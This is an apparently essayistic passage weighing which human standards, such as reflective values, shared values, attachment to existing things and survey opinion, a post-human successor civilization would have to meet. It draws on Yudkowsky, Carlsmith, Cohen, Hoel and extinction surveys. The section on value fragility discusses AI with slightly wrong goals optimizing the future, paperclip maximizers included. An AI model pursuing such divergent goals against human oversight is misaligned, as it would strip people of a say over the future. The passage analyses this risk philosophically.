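One person might put b, the worth of curious, caring aliens with no recognizable human goods, at 0.01, while another puts it at 0.9. Appealing to human standards does not settle their disagreement, because both people are human. Anyone who makes that appeal has to say which humans' values to use, and whether to use the values those humans have now.

The easiest standard to apply is what people value now, since researchers can ask them. But people's answers change with the wording of the question, as they did for the experience machine, and few people have thought about what a galaxy should contain. Two other possible standards are what people would value after reflection and what nearly all humans value. Each of the three standards gives a different list of required goods.

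### What people would value after reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humans would want under better conditions. LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition* describes these as conditions in which we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and "had grown up farther together". In the version given by Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people would know everything the AI knew and consider all the arguments. "We" means the humans who exist now. The AI would act on a wish only to the extent that most of them would share it under these conditions.

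Yudkowsky meant this as a goal for an AI, but it also works as a test of a successor civilization. Reflection might remove some goods from the list. A woman who refuses the experience machine only because she dreads the tank might stop insisting on contact with reality, and one who learned to follow an alien art might find that she had wanted human music only because it was familiar. Reflection could also add goods that nobody has thought of yet. The result depends partly on the conditions under which people reflect. Growing up together would probably make their values more alike, while learning more facts might not, so whoever chooses the conditions has some influence over the list.

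The philosopher David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) gives a more general account, in which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to want to want it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving does not value his drug. His ideal conditions are simpler than Yudkowsky's. A person has to imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible, then see whether she wants to want it. It is hard to imagine the species with the silent meetings this way, and someone who cannot imagine what the meetings are like is in no position to reject them.

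Lewis also asked who "we" are. If people would respond differently even under ideal conditions, his definition gives no single answer. Egan (2012) calls this a recurring problem for theories of this kind in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. One option is to count only what everyone would value, which may be very little. Another is to let each speaker use "we" to mean people like herself. The person who puts b at 0.01 and the one who puts it at 0.9 could then both be right about their own group's values, and there would be no single human verdict on the aliens.

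### What nearly all humans share

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has asked people in many countries how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. In 2001 he and Anat Bardi compared average rankings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, schoolteachers in 56 and students in 54. The order was much the same nearly everywhere. Benevolence (care for the people close to you), self-direction (which includes creativity, curiosity and freedom) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked highest. Power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest, with hedonism in the middle.

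These results support putting love and curiosity on a shared list. They give less support to novelty, which falls under what Schwartz calls "stimulation" (excitement, variety and challenge). That fits Hanson's suspicion that many people want less novelty than Yudkowsky thinks, but it doesn't show that they want none. Consciousness is not among Schwartz's values, presumably because nobody has had to choose whether to be conscious. Countries can also have similar averages while individuals within each differ greatly.

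Each good on a list can also have broad support even if most people would not accept the whole list. Suppose each good on a list of ten is essential to 90 per cent of people. If people's opinions about the goods are independent, only about 35 per cent would consider all ten essential (0.9¹⁰).

The natural remedy, keeping only the goods that nearly everyone requires, makes the test very lenient. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI does not act on wishes that humans don't share, but people can still pursue them. A successor civilization has no humans left to do that. If art is left off the list because some people don't need it, art could disappear and the civilization would still pass.

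### Whether humans are paperclip maximizers to each other

If a small difference in values can ruin a future, the differences between humans might be enough to ruin one. Carlsmith (2024) notes in *An even deeper atheism* that some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with a future of experience machines. Yudkowsky thinks such futures would be nearly worthless. If neither side would change its mind on reflection, Carlsmith's friends are in effect paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standards.

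Carlsmith finds that the usual reasons for expecting an AI's values to go wrong apply to people too. Soares expects the first AIs to be a tangle of conflicting drives, whose final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts, but human minds are also like that. Yudkowsky points out that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but does not "hit back" when the mind's goals match ours only in familiar cases, and reality does not correct human goals either.

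Even people who think alike can want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups argue in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. The classical utilitarians might then split over which pleasure is best, with each faction seeing matter used for the others' preferred pleasure as wasted. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so two people can value exactly the same kinds of thing and still disagree about who should have the galaxy's resources.

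The distrust can extend from other people to oneself. A woman's values may change slightly when she reads a book or falls in love. If any small change is ruinous, she can't trust herself next year, and the only safe ruler of the universe is her present self. This is the "deeper atheism" of Carlsmith's title. Yudkowsky has no faith that the universe or an arbitrary mind will produce good things, but he trusts human hearts, and the deeper atheist does not trust even those. Carlsmith neither holds this view nor attributes it to Yudkowsky. He thinks that some of the assumptions behind the fragility argument lead towards it unless something else blocks that conclusion.

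To see what could stop them, let δ be the smallest difference in values that ruins a future once a powerful agent optimizes for the wrong ones. Let h be the typical difference between two humans who have reflected separately, and a the difference between humans and some successor. Someone who trusts humans but not that successor needs

h < δ < a.

If value differences as large as those between thoughtful people are enough to ruin the future, most humans would ruin it by one another's standards. If they are not, a successor whose values are no further from yours than your neighbour's are would also do. Anyone who argues that value is fragile therefore has to distrust other humans or loosen the standard. Loosening it does not mean accepting a successor that only makes paperclips, because that successor's values could still differ from ours by much more than the standard allows. But the size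 of the difference depends on the particular successor, and the fragility argument alone does not establish it.

### Replies on behalf of other people

If everyone is about to die, that is a reason to work on something else before arguing over whose values should win, but it does not show that humans would be content with each other's futures. Some people who worry about AI compare having the argument in that situation to monkeys fighting over a poisoned banana. Carlsmith agrees that there are times to put such disputes aside.

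A more direct reply is that people's values would converge on reflection, because people have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, and an AI has none of these. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient claim that nobody has defended. The similarities make it likely that h is smaller than a for many possible AIs, but they don't show that h is smaller than δ.

People might also be able to share. Suppose a thousand factions divide 10²² stars equally, so that each gets 10¹⁹. If a faction's satisfaction grows in proportion to its stars, each gets a thousandth of the satisfaction it would have had as sole ruler. If satisfaction instead follows x/(1 + x), where x is the number of stars, each gets almost all the satisfaction it could have, so disagreement between humans would leave each faction only slightly worse off. Carlsmith points out that designers might be able to give an AI wants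 that level off in the same way, in which case the possibility of sharing would also make some AIs less frightening.

Carlsmith suspects that the problem comes from imagining a single agent with complete control. Humans have always had different values, but they live together tolerably because laws, rivals and the need to cooperate limit what each person can do to the others. AI could upset that balance, and even a stable balance would not help if none of the agents wanted anything good. Agents with good values therefore still need some power, though not complete control.

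One reader of his essay added an argument from population growth. With eight billion people on Earth instead of 800 million, each person has about a tenth of the relative power, and the newcomers don't share that person's exact values. Yet hardly anyone would expect to be better off in the less populated world. The reader concluded that adding agents with different values is not bad in itself, unless they are warlike or band together against everybody else. This argument works for people who can trade with the newcomers and enjoy what they make, but it is less reassuring about a successor civilization, which by definition goes on without human influence.

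Carlsmith believes that a great many humans would do much better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. If he is right, quite large differences in values need not make the future worthless, and "slightly wrong" values are less dangerous than some versions of the fragility argument imply.

### Attachment to what already exists

The standards so far differ over what goes on the list, but the political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to think that no list could be enough. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argued that people rightly want to keep existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with somewhat better ones. Someone who cares about a fine painting will not destroy it to replace it with a slightly finer one. People also keep things because of their own history with them. Cohen would have hated to lose an eraser he had kept since his early days as a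 lecturer, though he could easily have bought another.

Suppose our successors have every good on the list, in the same amounts humans would have had. If Cohen is right, something of value is still lost when they replace us. Adding more items won't help, because a list describes kinds of things, and new things can belong to the same kinds. Cohen wants to keep particular things, and even the most specific description can't guarantee that, since a perfect copy of a painting would fit the same description without being the original.

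Cohen did not think this reason always outweighs the benefits of a replacement, so his view does not make existing things an essential good. His view also applies less to the very distant future than to the handover, because almost everything people now treasure will be gone in a million years, whoever is alive then. The exceptions are things that last because each generation hands them on, such as languages, institutions and species.

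In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argues that people already have strong reasons to want humanity to continue, including their love of humanity and their wish for what they value to last. In earlier work, he asked readers to imagine that they would live out their natural lives, but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after they died. He thought that many of their present activities, such as cancer research, would then seem pointless.

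Our successors may not have to be human for these reasons to apply. Robots don't get cancer, so they could not give the cancer researcher what she wanted. But a composer might be quite happy with robot listeners who had grown up with her tradition and wanted to add to it. For her, a good successor has to continue her work, so aliens with equally good music who had never heard of her would not be a substitute.

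Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. The first is that we should bring about as many happy lives as possible, in which case happier successors would do just as well. The second is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and we should respond to that value by sustaining it. Someone who accepts only the second reason need not fill the galaxy with people, but she can't regard a happier species as a replacement for humanity, just as she wouldn't regard a new language as a replacement for a dead one.

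In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, an essay for his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which asks whether a future civilization still resembles anything in Shakespeare's plays and whether its members could still appreciate them. He thinks three futures would fail: one ruled by genetically enhanced people who despise everyone else, one full of intelligent machines with no consciousness, and one in which all minds merge. He thinks a galaxy of people who live for centuries could pass, noting that many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal.

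Hoel also claims that human ethics doesn't apply to societies too unlike our own. If so, he can't call those societies horrors, as he does a few paragraphs later. His test is also less restrictive than his slogan, "Humans forever!" Conscious robots who fell in love, envied each other and feared death might understand *Othello* very well. One of his readers objected that humanness is the first thing to get rid of, because it leads people to wipe out other species and ignore distant disasters. Hoel still prefers a human future, though he admits it might bring more religious wars and even another holocaust.

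### Whether this is only partiality

The obvious objection to Hoel is that he is taking his own side. A commenter on *Morally valuable post-human futures?* compares this to two soldiers on opposite sides in the First World War. Each believes that his country's victory would be good, but would have believed the opposite if he had been born across the border. They cannot both be right, so the commenter distrusts any reasoning that leads each soldier to favor his own side. The post's author replies that there is no impartial standpoint from which to compare values.

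Humans value their own children, home towns and species, and a judge who sets these attachments aside because they are partial is no longer using human standards.

But people are partial to some humans over others, not only to humans over other beings. The author speculates that people might measure consciousness by similarity to their own minds, and admits with some discomfort that an American would then have to consider someone in sub-Saharan Africa less conscious than another American. Carlsmith's argument followed a similar path and ended with one person trusting nobody else. Many people also value impartiality. A mother saves her own child from a fire without believing that the world would be worse if a stranger's child had lived instead. Similarly, she might fight for humanity's survival and still agree that the civilization that replaced it was good.

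Some philosophers would welcome the replacement. According to *Can human extinction due to AI be justified as good*, the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks we should embrace a universe of "blissful robots". The paper also mentions a compromise from Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that would give hedonium 99.99 per cent of the reachable resources and leave the rest to humanity or its descendants.

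There is even a way to justify such a split without favouring humans. Suppose that machines produce 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and that fairness between groups matters, so that the more welfare a group already has, the less each further unit of it adds to the good. If humans get x per cent of the resources and the machines get y per cent, one could maximize

√(1000y) + √x, where x + y = 100.

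The best split gives humans about 0.1 per cent. With a logarithm instead of the square root, it is half and half. The calculation gives an impartial person a reason to keep humans around, but it counts them as one group among several, and Cohen or Hoel would not recognize it as the reason they care.

### What people say about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to everyone. People who choose the second step regard extinction as uniquely bad, presumably because only extinction ends humanity's future. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the comparison, chose the second step but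 expected most people to choose the first.

Some participants read a different version, which was about zebras, described sterility instead of death, or reminded them to consider the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, humanity would otherwise go on for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working on extinction risks |
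|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British and American studies had 1,251 and 855 participants, so the large differences are probably not due to chance. The last group had only 71. For the general public, describing a wonderful future added about 27 points to the effect of a reminder. How people judge the loss of the future therefore depends heavily on what it contains, which would be surprising if they valued only humanity's survival. But everyone in the utopia is human, so we can't tell from the study whether people would feel the same about a utopia of robots.

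In earlier research, 78 per cent of 183 Americans called extinction bad when the only other answer was "not bad". Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, also let people answer that extinction within 100 years would be neither good nor bad. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69 and 66 per cent called it bad and about 7 per cent called it good. In a Chinese sample of 143, 70 per cent called it bad and 9 per cent called it good. If human standards are only what nearly all humans now agree on, extinction does not count as bad by those standards. People might agree more after reflection. Schubert and colleagues found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad.

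The most common reasons Coleman and colleagues' participants gave against human extinction were the loss of all human progress, a duty to future generations and the pain of those who die. Successors could prevent the loss of progress by inheriting what humans had learned. A gentle extinction could avoid the pain, though on average people still considered a painless extinction bad. But most participants had pictured a catastrophe in which everyone died with great suffering, so their answers are not about a peaceful succession.

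### What people say about artificial successors

*They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023) quotes a distinction between terminal extinction, in which our species dies out forever, and final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Surveys that ask simply about "extinction" do not separate the two.

Surveys about AI are a little more relevant. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 responses in all. In 2023, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. Most respondents thus wanted to forbid sentience in AI, the feature that philosophers most often require of a successor. The two views can be consistent, since a person can want any successors to be conscious and still prefer to have none. Some supporters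 of a ban may also worry that sentient machines would suffer.

Later polls also show caution. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, though its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for such rules. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 64 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. Almost 66 per cent agreed that it would allow humanity to go beyond its current limits. At least about 30 per cent therefore agreed with both, so expecting the boundary between humans and machines to blur apparently does not make everyone pessimistic.

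No study seems to have asked a representative sample which goods a successor civilization would need. Inglis asked about only one future, in which every sentient being is connected to a pleasure machine. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked what a future civilization should strive for and whether people would want an AI helper to be conscious, but his 14,866 respondents volunteered for a survey that accompanied his book on AI. His question about what a civilization should strive for also differs from the question of which goods it must contain.

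A better study could add a fourth outcome to Parfit's three, in which humanity dies out peacefully and leaves conscious, curious successors who care about each other. Other participants would read the same description with one of these goods missing. If participants judged the outcome slightly worse without curiosity, but no better than final extinction without consciousness, that would be some direct evidence, so far lacking, about which goods people consider essential.
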